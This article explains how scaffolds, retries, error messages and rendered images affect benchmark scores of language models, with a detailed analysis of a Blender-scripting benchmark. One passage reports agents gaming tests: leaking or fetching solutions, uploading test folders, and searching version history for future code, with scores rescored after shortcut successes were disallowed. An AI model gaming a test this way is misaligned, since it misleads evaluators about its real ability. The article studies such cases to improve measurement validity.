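# How execution feedback, retrieved documentation and other scaffolding change the measured capability of language models

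## What a score measures when a model is tested inside a scaffold

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. In a single call, software converts the input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, the model generates further tokens one at a time, and the software converts those back into text. Input and output together must fit within a fixed number of tokens, called the context window, and nothing carries over from one call to the next. Hugging Face's glossary for developers, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), states that a bare model "answers one prompt and stops."

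Researchers measure what models can do by giving them a set of tasks, called a benchmark, and counting how many they complete. Early benchmarks were mostly single-turn, meaning they called the model once per task, with no feedback or second attempt. Most tests of programming or computer use now run the model inside a scaffold, often called a "harness", which is the surrounding software that provides prompts, tools, loops, memory and a stopping rule.

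A scaffold's system prompt puts standing instructions in front of the task, and its list of tools describes actions the model may request, such as running a command or searching the web. The model can only output a request in an agreed format, which the scaffold reads and executes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In its example, a user asks for a diagram in a project's README file. The model outputs a request for the shell command that prints the file, and Codex runs the command, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool request. Each call contains the whole history, which is the only memory the model has of its own work. When the history grows too long for the context window, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

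Execution feedback is output from running the model's code, such as compiler errors, test results, or the tracebacks Python prints when a program crashes. The scaffold gives this output to the model before the model tries again. Retrieval means searching a collection of documents and placing the best matches in the prompt. In documentation retrieval, the collection is a software library's reference pages.

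### The ReAct loop

Most scaffolds descend from the design introduced in *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), whose name joins "reasoning" and "acting". The model alternates between thoughts, which are free text, and actions. After each action, the environment returns an observation. When the paper was published, models still had to learn this format from a few worked examples in the prompt.

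Suppose the task is to write a script that reads a file of orders and prints total sales for each month. The model's first thought is to load the file, group the rows by month and add up the amounts. Its first action is to run a script that does this using a column called "date". The scaffold runs the script and returns an observation, a Python error showing that no column has that name. The model's next thought is that the column may have a different name, and its next action is to print the first line of the file. The observation shows two column names, "order_date" and "amount". The model corrects the script, the scaffold runs it and returns twelve totals, and the model submits the script as its answer.

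A single-turn test would have recorded a failure here. Yet the two scripts differ by only one word, which was in a file the model could not open in a single call. In other cases, the first script fails because of a slip that a fresh attempt would probably have avoided. The error message may then have contributed nothing, but the final score is the same.

In Yao and colleagues' formal description of the loop, the model receives a context c_t at step t, made up of all earlier observations and actions plus the latest observation, and picks its next action from a probability distribution π(a_t | c_t). ReAct enlarges the set of permitted actions from A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought is an action in L. It changes nothing in the outside world and returns no observation, but it joins the context, so later steps can use it.

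The ReAct design later became popular, but its original results were mixed. The ReAct paper tested PaLM-540B, a Google model, with a small Wikipedia tool that could search for a page, look up a string within it, and finish with an answer. On FEVER, a set of factual claims to verify, ReAct scored 60.9%, against 58.9% for acting without thoughts and 56.3% for reasoning without tools. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for reasoning alone. Sampling 21 chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer, without access to Wikipedia, scored 33.4%. Combining this method with ReAct raised the score to 35.1%.

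The reason for ReAct's gains is also in dispute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that its performance on AlfWorld, a text game about household tasks, came from the close similarity between the prompt's worked examples and the task, not from interleaving thoughts with actions. ReAct has nonetheless become the standard baseline. *ReAct Agent*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, recommends measuring more complex designs against it and warns that it can be surprisingly hard to beat across varied tasks.

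### The score as a function

A benchmark result therefore depends on at least three things. Write it as

S(m, s, b),

the average share of tasks completed by model m in scaffold s under budget b, where the budget covers tokens, time, money and the number of attempts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, use a similar notation with two terms, and count the budget as part of the scaffold. There is a good reason to keep it separate. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, found that moving an OpenAI model from the Codex scaffold to another one, Terminus-2, lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget per task closed the gap. What looked like a worse scaffold was largely a slower one.

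Capability can then be defined relative to a user. Let Σ(U) be the set of scaffolds that a user U could build. The capability of the model for that user, under budget b, is

Cap(m, b, U) = the maximum of S(m, s, b) over all s in Σ(U).

A test uses only one or a few scaffolds. If the tested scaffold belongs to Σ(U), its score cannot exceed the maximum, so a measured score is a lower bound on capability. A model that completes a task in any scaffold can do the task, but a model that fails in one scaffold might still succeed in another. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI evaluation, argues that a capability claim that doesn't describe this set-up is really a claim about a testing configuration.

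Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance after training, through prompts, tools, scaffolds, more attempts or light fine-tuning (a short round of further training). The elicitation gap is the difference between a measured score and the score the same model would reach with better elicitation, or Cap(m, b, U) − S(m, s, b) in the notation above. Nobody can observe this gap directly, because the maximum includes scaffolds that nobody has built yet. Evaluators can observe how much scores vary among the scaffolds they have tried, and the variation can be large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found a difference of 28 points between the best and worst of three scaffolds for one model. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which gains from elicitation matched those from five to twenty times more training compute.

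A larger token budget can likewise raise performance but not lower it, at least for a user who can leave part of it unused. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites simulated cyberattacks in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI advises reporting the result in such cases as a lower-bound estimate.

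### Scores that come out too high

The lower-bound argument assumes that S is a true average and that every counted success is genuine. The first assumption can fail by chance. If an evaluator tries ten scaffolds on the same 100 tasks, and each scaffold has a true success rate of 50%, the best of the ten will score about 58% on average by luck alone. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, warns that elicitation can overfit as well as fall short.

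Leaked answers break the second assumption, and the scaffold itself may be the source of the leak. The team that runs Terminal-Bench has listed several cases from its public leaderboard. One company's agent carried encrypted solutions inside its program file. Another company's set-up uploaded each task's tests folder along with the agent, which the company called an accident. A third agent started by writing itself a file of notes, and in multiple instances the notes included a solution fetched from the internet. The team rescored those trials to zero. Models also find leaks that nobody planted. NIST, the US standards institute, describes a benchmark that asked coding agents to fix bugs in a project, where agents searched the project's version history and found information about its future state. NIST argues that the validity of a measurement depends on whether the solution violated the evaluator's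 intent, regardless of whether the model broke a stated rule.

Such corrections can be large. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by the time a human would need. OpenAI reports that METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after reviewers disallowed successes obtained through shortcuts.

A scaffold can also inflate a score, less obviously, by telling the model whether its answer was correct. Inspect's ReAct agent allows one submission by default, but an evaluator can set a higher limit. The task's scorer then checks each submission, and the model can continue and resubmit if it is wrong. UK AISI argues that this is often realistic, since an engineer can try several fixes for a bug and run the tests to see which one works. That holds when the user has the tests. Unlike a traceback, which anyone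 who runs the code can see, the result of a hidden test suite is available only to the evaluator, so a scaffold that passes it on gives the model help it would not have in use.

### What repeated attempts are worth

Even a bare "wrong, try again" can add a great deal. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, and let the attempts be independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

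1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.4 and k = 3, this gives 1 − 0.6³ = 0.784. The score nearly doubles, although the model's chance of success on each attempt is unchanged.

A loop that lets a model retry with feedback adds both information and attempts. To isolate the effect of the information, the loop needs to be compared with resampling, which means asking the model again from the original prompt with no information about the failed attempt. Suppose a single attempt scores 40%, a loop that returns error messages over three attempts scores 70%, and resampling over three attempts scores 78%. The loop scores 30 points more than a single attempt, but the error messages lowered the score by 8 points compared with resampling. This is quite possible, because a model that sees its own failed attempt may stay stuck on it. Yao and colleagues reported a frequent error in which the model kept repeating its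 earlier thoughts and actions.

Evaluators cannot safely calculate the control from the average score, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a 0.8 chance of solving each task in half of a benchmark and no chance on the rest. The average for one attempt is again 40%, but three independent attempts give a 0.992 chance on each task in the first half and still no chance on the second, or 49.6% overall. The same loop's 70% is a gain of about 20 points over that baseline, and some of the gain must come from tasks that resampling could never solve. The formula applies to each task separately, and the results are then averaged, which is how *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) defines the quantity.

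Researchers call this quantity pass@k, and estimating it has a small trap of its own. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) showed that putting a task's measured success rate in place of p gives too low a result on average. Its remedy is to draw n samples, more than k, count the c that are correct, and compute

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all failures. With ten samples, four of them correct, and k = 3, the estimate is 1 − 20/120, or 0.833, where the simpler formula gives 0.784. The estimator requires independent draws from the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses, so the successive attempts inside a repair loop do not qualify.

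Pass@k credits the model if any of its attempts succeeds, so using it assumes that someone can tell which one did. A fair control must therefore also accept answers by the same rule as the loop it is compared with. If the loop stops as soon as a program runs without crashing, the resampling run should too.

### Three questions for one number

Zhang and colleagues observe that people read the same score as a property of the model, as a sign of the field's progress on a benchmark, and as a property of the agent. They argue that only the last reading is well defined, given how scores are now reported. For an evaluator, the useful distinction is between what the model does unaided, what a product built on it does, and the most anyone could get from the model.

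A single-turn score with a plain prompt comes closest to measuring unaided performance, although it still depends on how the prompt is worded and how the answer is extracted. For a product, the relevant scaffold is the one that ships, run within the budget its users will pay for. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states that testing an agent means testing the scaffold and the model together. Where customers expect reliable behaviour every time, it also recommends a stricter measure, the chance that all k attempts succeed, which is p^k when each attempt succeeds with probability p. A model with p = 0.4 succeeds three times in a row only 6.4% of the time, while a user who can try three times and recognise a success gets one 78.4% of the time.

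Evaluations for dangerous capabilities are concerned with that last person, so they aim to measure Cap(m, b, U) where U is an attacker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls for evaluators to enhance the model as much as a motivated bad actor would, by fine-tuning, prompting or extra computation. It acknowledges that there will always be another way to improve the score, so there is no clear point at which an evaluator has done enough.

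## Error messages returned to models that write Blender scripts

Blender is a free program for making 3D models, and Python scripts can control almost all of it. 3DCodeBench, a benchmark released in 2026, tests whether language models can build objects by writing such scripts. When a script fails, Blender usually produces a specific error message. The 3DCodeBench team found that the average share of scripts that ran, across eleven models, rose from 69% to 97% when a scaffold returned this message to the model. For most of the models, the team also recorded how many of the fixed scripts came from a second attempt in which the model had not seen an error message.

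### How the benchmark scores an object

The benchmark has 212 tasks, one for each category of object, such as a fish, a lobster or a bathroom sink. The reference objects come from Infinigen, a program that generates 3D objects and scenes from code. Each task has a text version, which gives the model a written description, and an image version, which gives it four pictures of the reference object from different sides. In both versions, the model must reply with a single Python script for Blender 5.0 that builds only the object, using Blender's own modules and a short list of other libraries. The reply must contain only code, but the scaffold strips out the formatting marks that models tend to put around it.

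The test software runs each script in a fresh copy of Blender, with a limit of 240 seconds, and renders the result from four sides. Executability is the share of scripts that run to the end and produce at least one mesh, a surface made of connected polygons. A script can fail by crashing, leaving no mesh in the scene, producing something Blender cannot render, or running out of time.

A plain cube would pass this test whatever the task was, so the team also measured how closely each object resembles what the model was asked to build. One measure uses SigLIP-2, a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers that are similar when the items match. The image version compares each render with the reference picture from the same angle, and the text version compares the renders with the description. Typical scores are about 0.8 for images and 0.18 for text, so a gain on one version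 can't be compared with a gain on the other.

A second measure, Uni3D, works in a similar way on the 3D shape itself. It takes 8,192 points from the surface of each object and compares the generated object with the reference on a scale whose maximum is 1. The third, Chamfer distance, is purely geometric. Let P be the points from the generated object and P* those from the reference, after centring both objects and scaling them to the same size. The distance is

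CD = min over θ of [ mean over p in P* of min over q in R_θP of ‖p − q‖² + mean over q in R_θP of min over p in P* of ‖p − q‖² ],

where R_θ turns the generated object by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. In words, the software finds the nearest point on the other object for every point, averages the squared distances in both directions, and keeps the best of the four rotations. Lower is better.

The team also set up a public website where people chose between two objects without knowing which models had made them. Executability predicted these choices less well than any other automatic measure. Claude Opus 4.7 produced a working script for 91% of tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro for about 70%, yet voters ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro well above Claude Opus 4.7. This is partly because the website only shows objects from scripts that ran. Still, a large rise in executability may be weak evidence that the objects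 are better.

### Scripts for an older Blender

A script controls Blender through its application programming interface (API), the set of commands, options and names that Blender accepts. Some of these change between versions, and a model that learned from older scripts will keep writing code that no longer works. 3DCodeBench attributes about 90% of first-attempt failures to mismatches with the Blender 5.0 API.

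The team left two older or smaller models out of the main results because they produced working scripts for less than 10% of the text tasks, which was too few objects for a reliable average of shape quality. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a working script for 7.1% of the text tasks and 21.7% of the image tasks, and GPT-5.4 Nano for 6.1% and 16.5%. API mismatches caused about 85% of the two models' failures. Some scripts set a material property called "Specular", which no longer exists under that name, some used a smoothing option that Blender has removed, and others used an incorrect modifier name, "SUBSURFACE".

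That last error looks more like a slip of memory than outdated knowledge, since Blender's name for the modifier is "SUBSURF". A model that has misremembered a name may get it right on the next attempt, but one that has never seen a new name can only guess, avoid the feature, or get the name from somewhere else.

The team concludes that the two excluded models lacked knowledge of Blender 5.0, not the ability to design objects. This is plausible, but the team did not test it. It says the models "cannot recover from the cascade of mismatches", yet it never gave them the error messages. It could also have checked by running the same scripts in an older version of Blender.

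The 7.1% score is a fair estimate of how often Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a working Blender 5.0 script in one attempt with no reference material, which is useful to someone who plans to use it that way. It is nearly worthless as an estimate of the model's ability to design 3D objects, because if a script crashes on an outdated name in its tenth line, the score contains no information about the shape the other two hundred lines would have built. In the notation of the previous section, S(m, s, b) may be far below Cap(m, b, U) for any user who can look up the new names, but nobody has measured the difference.

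Correcting a single name may not be enough, because Python stops at the first error and doesn't reveal any that come after it. Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *3DCodeVerse*, a later project on 3D programming. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, wrote 212 scripts for 3DCodeBench, and none of them ran. Most failed immediately on commands for clearing the scene, which are usually among the first lines of a script. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on a large collection of working 3D programs, 84.9% of its scripts ran. For a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, the share rose from 51.9% to 92.9%. The collection draws partly on 3DCodeBench's own published material, so these models had been trained on scripts much like the ones in the test.

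3DCodeBench also varied how much a model could reason before it wrote the script. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's executability rose by about 19 points from the lowest setting to the highest, while the strongest models changed by fewer than five. Because the prompt was the same at every setting, Flash Lite must already have been able to produce some of the right names, or work around the wrong ones, without outside information, but it did so only when it could reason long enough to consider alternatives.

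### What the model receives after a crash

When a script fails, the scaffold sends the model a new request with the same standing instructions. The message contains the original task, the complete previous script and Blender's error output. It also includes the type of failure, the number of meshes and views that the script produced, and the attempt number. The scaffold limits the error output to 3,000 characters. If the output is longer, the scaffold uses 70% of that space for the beginning and 30% for the end, which preserves the last lines of a Python traceback, where the actual error appears.

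The message ends with a list of common causes for each type of failure, including a mismatch with the Blender 5.0 API, and with an instruction not to simply retry the same approach. The first prompt did not contain this small amount of extra help, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the traceback.

The 3DCodeBench loop allows at most two retries with feedback and stops at the first script that renders, so it leaves scripts that worked the first time unchanged. Requests include no conversation history. On a second retry, the model receives the latest script and error but nothing about the first script, whereas the ReAct loop in the previous section keeps every earlier step in the context.

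Error messages vary in how much information they give the model. When a script uses an option that does not exist, Blender normally lists the valid options, and the model can copy the right one. When a script looks up "Specular", the error only reports that the key does not exist, so the model has to recall or guess the replacement. Both would count as execution feedback, although only the first includes the information the model needs to fix the script.

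The team ran the loop on eleven models and on both versions of the tasks. Average executability rose from 0.692 to 0.972. In a more detailed breakdown, the averages are 0.702 and 0.974, and the starting figure is higher because two Claude models and GPT-5.5 have slightly better first-attempt results there. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from 41.0% to 91.0% on the text version, and Claude Opus 4.7 went from 92.5% to 100%. The gap between these two models shrank from more than 50 points to 9, so a ranking based on single attempts would greatly overstate the difference for anyone who can run a script and paste in the error. The retries cost $55.54 in total for the seven models whose costs the team lists.

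### Second attempts without feedback

Some of these scripts would have worked on a second attempt without the error message. For nine of the eleven models, the team separated the recovered scripts that came from a fresh attempt at the original prompt, with no feedback, from those that came after the model had seen the traceback. The table shows each model's totals across the text and image versions.

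| Model | Failed at first | Recovered by a fresh attempt | Recovered with the traceback | Never recovered | Fresh attempts as a share of recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 191 | 93 | 72 | 26 | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 178 | 57 | 91 | 30 | 39% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 196 | 85 | 81 | 30 | 51% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 189 | 99 | 80 | 10 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67 | 44 | 20 | 3 | 69% |
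| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27 | 18 | 9 | 0 | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 114 | 89 | 23 | 2 | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57 | 43 | 14 | 0 | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 | 21 | 3 | 0 | 88% |
| All nine | 1,043 | 549 | 393 | 101 | 58% |

Fresh attempts account for 549 of the 942 recoveries (58%), and for 215 of 284 (76%) among the Claude and GPT models alone. Across all 3,816 cases (nine models, 212 tasks, two versions of each task), the first script ran in 72.7%. A fresh attempt raised this to 87.1%, and retries with the traceback raised it to 97.4%. About 14 of the roughly 25 points gained therefore came without any feedback.

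The team attributes most of the improvement to API mismatches that models could easily fix once they saw the traceback. This explanation does not fit the team's breakdown for the Claude and GPT models, since about three quarters of their recovered scripts came from attempts where no traceback was visible. These models evidently knew how to write a script that Blender 5.0 accepts but failed to do so on one particular try. The team had the models choose each token with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a script with an outdated name on one try and a correct script on the next.

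However, the 58% does not show what share of the benefit resampling alone would provide. Every failed task seems to have received a fresh attempt first, and only tasks that failed again were retried with the traceback. The fresh attempts recovered 549 of 1,043 failures, or 53%. The retries with the traceback recovered 393 of the remaining 494, or 80%, although these tasks were presumably harder. That is evidence in favour of the traceback, but the model probably had up to two tries per task with it and only one fresh attempt. The team describes two retries but counts three attempts, which suggests one fresh attempt followed by two with feedback.

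The experiment did not include runs in which the model received the same number of attempts, all of them fresh, but we can estimate the most that such runs could have achieved. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite recovered 57 of its 178 failures, or 32%, on the fresh attempt. If each of the remaining 121 tasks also had a 32% chance on every further attempt, two more attempts would recover 1 − 0.68² of them, which is 54%, or about 65 scripts, whereas the model recovered 91 with the traceback.

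Actual fresh attempts would probably have recovered fewer than 65, because tasks that have already failed twice tend to be harder than average. For Flash Lite, then, the feedback was worth at least 26 more scripts than resampling, give or take some luck. The same calculation for the five Claude and GPT models, done one model at a time and added up, gives 68 scripts, and with the traceback they recovered 69. The advantage of feedback for these models could be close to zero. It could also be large, if the tasks they failed twice were ones that no number of fresh attempts would have solved. (If the loop in fact allowed only one retry with the traceback, the estimates for resampling fall and the traceback looks better for every model.)

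The pattern is at least consistent with the expected causes of failure. A weaker model is more likely not to know the right name, so the error message helps it, while a stronger model that knows the name but made a mistake needs only another try. This remains a guess until someone runs the missing control, as researchers have done with ordinary Python problems.

### Averages over successes and averages over all tasks

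More scripts that run means more objects to score for shape, and this complicates any comparison of quality before and after the loop. Let E_i be 1 if the script for task i ran and 0 if it failed, let D_i be the quality of the resulting object, and let N be the number of tasks. 3DCodeBench uses two averages. The conditional mean covers only the successes:

D_cond = Σ E_i D_i / Σ E_i.

The penalized mean covers all tasks and counts each failure as zero:

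D_pen = (1/N) Σ E_i D_i.

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks and on its first attempt solves the five easiest, each with a similarity of 0.6. The conditional mean is 0.6 and the penalized mean is 3.0/10, or 0.3. The retry loop then recovers four harder tasks, each with a similarity of 0.4. The conditional mean falls to 4.6/9, about 0.51, while the penalized mean rises to 4.6/10, or 0.46. The conditional mean falls only because it now includes harder tasks; the first five objects are unchanged.

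Neither average is sufficient alone. When higher scores are better, the penalized mean equals executability multiplied by the conditional mean, so it can rise just because more scripts run. Fine-tuning had this effect on Qwen3.8-27B. Gao and colleagues scored how closely the surface of each generated object matched the reference, counting failures as zero, and the average rose from 0.214 to 0.374. Dividing each average by the corresponding executability gives a conditional mean of about 0.41 before fine-tuning and 0.40 after. Far more of the model's scripts ran, but the shapes they produced were on average no closer to the reference. As in the ten-task example, the conditional mean after fine-tuning includes tasks for which the model previously couldn't produce a working script, so it may hide some improvement on the other tasks.

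3DCodeBench reports the effect of the retry loop as a change in the penalized mean, which counts each failure as zero. SigLIP-2 similarity rose by 0.128 on average and increased for every model on both versions of the tasks. Almost any object that renders will raise this mean, so it is more informative to divide the gain by the share of tasks recovered, which gives the typical quality of the recovered objects. On the image version, Gemini 3 Flash gained 0.365 while its executability rose by 46.2 points, which works out to a similarity of about 0.79 per recovered object. Objects from its successful first attempts averaged about 0.81, so by this measure the recovered objects were nearly as good.

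The Uni3D results are harder to accept. GPT-5.5 recovered 6 of 212 tasks on the image version. No object can score above 1, so six recoveries can raise the penalized mean by at most 6/212, or 0.028, but the reported gain is 0.145. Gemini 3 Flash's reported gain of 0.013 is too small. It recovered nearly half of the image tasks, so that gain implies the recovered objects had an average similarity of about 0.03, when its objects normally score around 0.5.

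The team attributes the small gains of the lighter Gemini models and the Gemma models to simpler meshes, but a simple mesh is unlikely to score as low as 0.03, and Gemini 3.5 Flash gained more than 0.2. More likely, the software failed to score many objects, sometimes before the loop and sometimes after it, and recorded them as zeros. If so, these failures produced some of the apparent change in shape quality, as well as the team's finding that the loop improves shape more for stronger models than for weaker ones.

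Chamfer distance has a different weakness. Lower is better, so scoring a failed task as zero would reward failure. Each failed task instead receives 1.5 times the worst distance among that run's successes, which means one very badly shaped object can increase the penalty for every task that still fails. This may be why the average distance for Gemini 3.5 Flash got slightly worse after the loop, even though its executability nearly doubled.

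### Coding agents on the same tasks

The retry loop gives the model no choice about what to do next. The team also tested coding agents, which let the model decide when to run the script, what to change and when to stop. The team ran nine models on the text version, each in a scaffold from its own developer, such as Claude Code for the Claude models and Codex for the GPT models. Each agent had 10 to 15 minutes per task, an empty script file, and a helper program that ran Blender and printed the output.

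Average executability rose from 0.716 with a single attempt to 0.995 with agents. (The team's discussion, which covers eight of the models, gives a rise from 0.747 to 0.973.) The simple retry loop achieved most of this improvement without an agent, bringing the same nine models to an average of 0.970 on the text version. The agents' additional freedom and time added about 2.5 percentage points, mainly for the lighter Gemini models, which still had failures after the retry loop.

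To test whether the agents also built better objects, the team compared only tasks where both the single attempt and the agent produced a working script. Both averages therefore cover the same tasks, which avoids the problem with conditional means. Quality hardly changed. On average, Uni3D similarity changed by −0.003, SigLIP-2 similarity by −0.010 and Chamfer distance by +0.001. The team concludes that the scaffolds fix simple errors in using the API but do not produce more accurate shapes.

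That conclusion needs two qualifications. The comparison leaves out every task that the agent rescued, because the single attempt had failed on those tasks. The agents had also been told to keep working on the script until it ran successfully and produced a mesh. An agent with this instruction has no reason to continue once a crude version of the object renders, and it may fix a crash by deleting the detail that caused it. The result shows that agents told to produce a running script do not improve the object's shape along the way. An agent told to match the description, and able to inspect its own work, might behave differently. The team partly tested this by returning rendered images to some of the models, with mixed results.

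The distinction between a script that runs and one that produces the right shape can be lost when benchmark results are reported elsewhere. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports a 3DCodeBench score of 54.0% for Grok 4.6 in the company's own coding agent, Grok Build, compared with 49.9% for Claude Opus 5. The card calls this score a "reward" based on executability and shape fidelity, but gives no formula for combining them. Other coding agents got almost every script to run, so a score near 50% probably reflects inaccurate shapes more than crashes, but the card doesn't give enough detail to confirm this.

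By late 2026, crashes had become a minor problem for the strongest models. *3DCodeEdit* (2026) asked models to modify existing Blender programs, about half of them taken from 3DCodeBench, in a single attempt with no feedback. This is easier than writing a program from scratch, because the existing program already contains many commands that the current version of Blender accepts. Claude Opus 5.5 returned a program that ran and rendered in 99.3% of tasks, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 96.1%. But Claude Opus 5.5 made all the requested changes correctly and kept the rest of the object intact in only 69.9% of tasks. Crashes and failed renders made up about 2% of its failures. In nearly all the others, the program ran without a Blender error, so a loop that returns only error messages would have returned nothing.

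## Rendered images returned to the model

A script can run without an error and still build a chair with a missing leg, which a picture of the chair would show. Renderer feedback gives the model images of what its code produced before it tries again. In CADCodeVerify (2024), a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, inspected renders of its own computer-aided designs and corrected the code. The method has since become common. *3DCodeVerse* (Gao et al.) lists eight earlier scaffolds for 3D programming, seven of which return images to the model.

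### From a picture to a line of code

A traceback always gives the correct line where the program stopped. When the model gets an image of a bad chair instead, it has to notice that a leg floats above the floor, decide whether the request allows that, and work out which of several hundred lines sets the leg's height, and it can fail at any of these steps.

Models are moderately good at the first two. *3DCodeBench* (Gao, Shu and colleagues, 2026) showed four Google models pairs of objects that people had already voted on. Each model judged the pairs once from four renders of each object and once from the two scripts alone. Where both the person and the model picked a winner, they agreed 74% to 77% of the time when the model had the renders, and 63% to 68% when it had only the code. So the models get information from the renders that they can't work out from the script. Some of the remaining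 disagreement is probably a matter of taste, since each vote came from one person.

Choosing the better of two rendered objects is easier than finding the line of code to change. *VisEditBench* (2026) tests whether models can edit the code behind a chart from visual feedback, such as an image with a marked region. In a review of 500 outputs, it found charts that rendered without the requested edit, labels moved to the wrong region, and arrows that still pointed to the wrong data.

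### One round of visual self-critique

3DCodeBench tested renderer feedback on five of its lighter models. The rendering loop starts only from scripts that already ran, so it cannot raise executability, which the error-message loop had brought close to 100%.

Blender renders the object from four sides, and the scaffold sends these renders to the model with the model's own script and the original description. In the image version, four reference pictures taken from the same angles replace the description. The model can accept the object and give a one-sentence reason, or it can list the faults in up to 100 words and write a complete new script. The prompt ranks the faults to look for, starting with missing parts. It also tells the model to accept an object with only minor faults, and the image version warns that every rewrite risks breaking working code.

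The scaffold then runs any new script, and the model gets at most one more round. In the image version, the scaffold restores the earlier script if the new one fails to render, but a new object that renders and looks worse still replaces the old one.

The team used SigLIP-2, the similarity measure from the previous section, to score each object before and after the loop. The table shows the average change and how many objects' scores rose or fell.

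| Model | Text: average change | Text: rose / fell | Image: average change | Image: rose / fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.0030 | 46 / 31 | −0.0062 | 36 / 46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | +0.0057 | 36 / 29 | −0.0081 | 32 / 39 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.0062 | 36 / 18 | +0.0126 | 40 / 20 |
| Gemma 4 26B | +0.0085 | 50 / 19 | −0.0063 | 34 / 48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.0055 | 47 / 34 | −0.0088 | 21 / 36 |

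These are small changes. Relative to typical scores on each version, the gains are roughly 2% to 5% and the losses about 1%.

The paper discusses only four models, describes their losses on the image version as uniform, and concludes that the losses come from the task, not from the model. Its table includes a fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, which improved on both versions. That model's gain on the image version is also the image result least likely to be due to chance. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, a split as uneven as its 40 to 20 would occur between 1% and 2% of the time, while one as uneven as Gemma 4 31B's, the most lopsided of the four losses, would occur about 6% of the time.

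The gains on the text version may also be too high. The team describes the restore step only for the image version, where the scaffold used it for 26% to 28% of the smaller models' objects. On the text version, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite started with 129 working scripts. It accepted two immediately, and 65 scores rose or fell, which leaves 62 unexplained. Some of the 62 were probably rewrites that no longer rendered. The average probably leaves such failures out, because if it had counted them as zero, breaking 2% to 5% of the working scripts would have cancelled the gains in the table.

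### What the similarity score misses

3DCodeBench attributes the losses on the image version mainly to its metric. Scores there were already near the highest such objects reach, which left little room to improve. SigLIP-2 also responds more to overall appearance than to fine geometry, so a correctly reshaped leg can lower the score if it changes the outline. The paper reports that several objects in a sample of those whose scores fell were visibly better than before.

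The point about the ceiling doesn't fit Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started with the highest similarity of the five models, about 0.82, and was the only one to gain. The inspection is better evidence, but it covered only losses, and a metric that scores some improvements as losses may also score some damage as improvement.

In an earlier check, SigLIP-2's average scores for twelve models had a correlation of 0.96 with the models' ratings from human votes. But that check compared whole models, and a measure that ranks models correctly can still be too coarse to compare two versions of the same stool.

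The team predicts that a stricter geometric measure would turn the losses into gains. It could test this by using its existing scripts to compute Chamfer distance and Uni3D similarity before and after each rewrite. A better test would have people compare the two versions, for both wins and losses, without knowing which came first.

Even then, the experiment would not isolate the effect of the images. A model in this loop also sees its own script again and receives a list of common faults, and it might have made some of the same corrections without the images.

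### Removing only the images

A few studies from 2026 include the missing control. In *How Far Can Coding Agents Go in Visual Generation?* (2026), an agent running GPT-6 Astra drew two-dimensional pictures by writing code. It received the results of running its code in both conditions, but saw the canvas after each drawing turn in only one. Without the images, 83.0% of the drawings passed a structural check, compared with 85.6% with them. An agent that writes the coordinates of every shape can evidently work out most of the layout without seeing it. The images might matter more for qualities that this check doesn't cover, or for 3D objects, where the final shape is harder to predict from the code.

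*Coding with Eyes* (2026) measured separately how screenshots help agents find and fix faults in programs with graphical interfaces. With text feedback only, the scaffold resolved 24.79% of tasks. Showing the screen to the testing agent raised this to 27.64%, and also giving the repair agent a screenshot of the bug raised it only to 28.29%. The images helped the scaffold find faults but added little once it had a written description of them.

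*SVRepair* (2026) reports a similarly small effect for a system that repairs software. Visual feedback raised the number of resolved cases from 169 to 172 out of 517. The model received this feedback on 162 of the 517 cases and resolved eight of them, compared with none without it. The run with feedback must therefore have resolved five fewer of the other 355 cases, where the model received no images in either run. This chance difference is larger than the overall gain of three cases.

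*3DHarnessBench* (2026) varies how much an agent sees of the object it has to copy, from one fixed picture to four. The agent can render its own work in both settings, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of returning rendered images.

An image may be more useful once software has turned it into numbers. FigMirror is a set of instructions and tools that the coding agent Codex uses to redraw a figure in the style of a reference. The agent normally measures properties of the reference. *FigMirror* (2026) found that the overall score fell by 3.7 points, and its appearance component by 7.2, when the agent had to estimate and correct these properties by eye. Removing a second agent that reviewed the drafts lowered the overall score by only 2.1 points.

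### Images as one part of a larger scaffold

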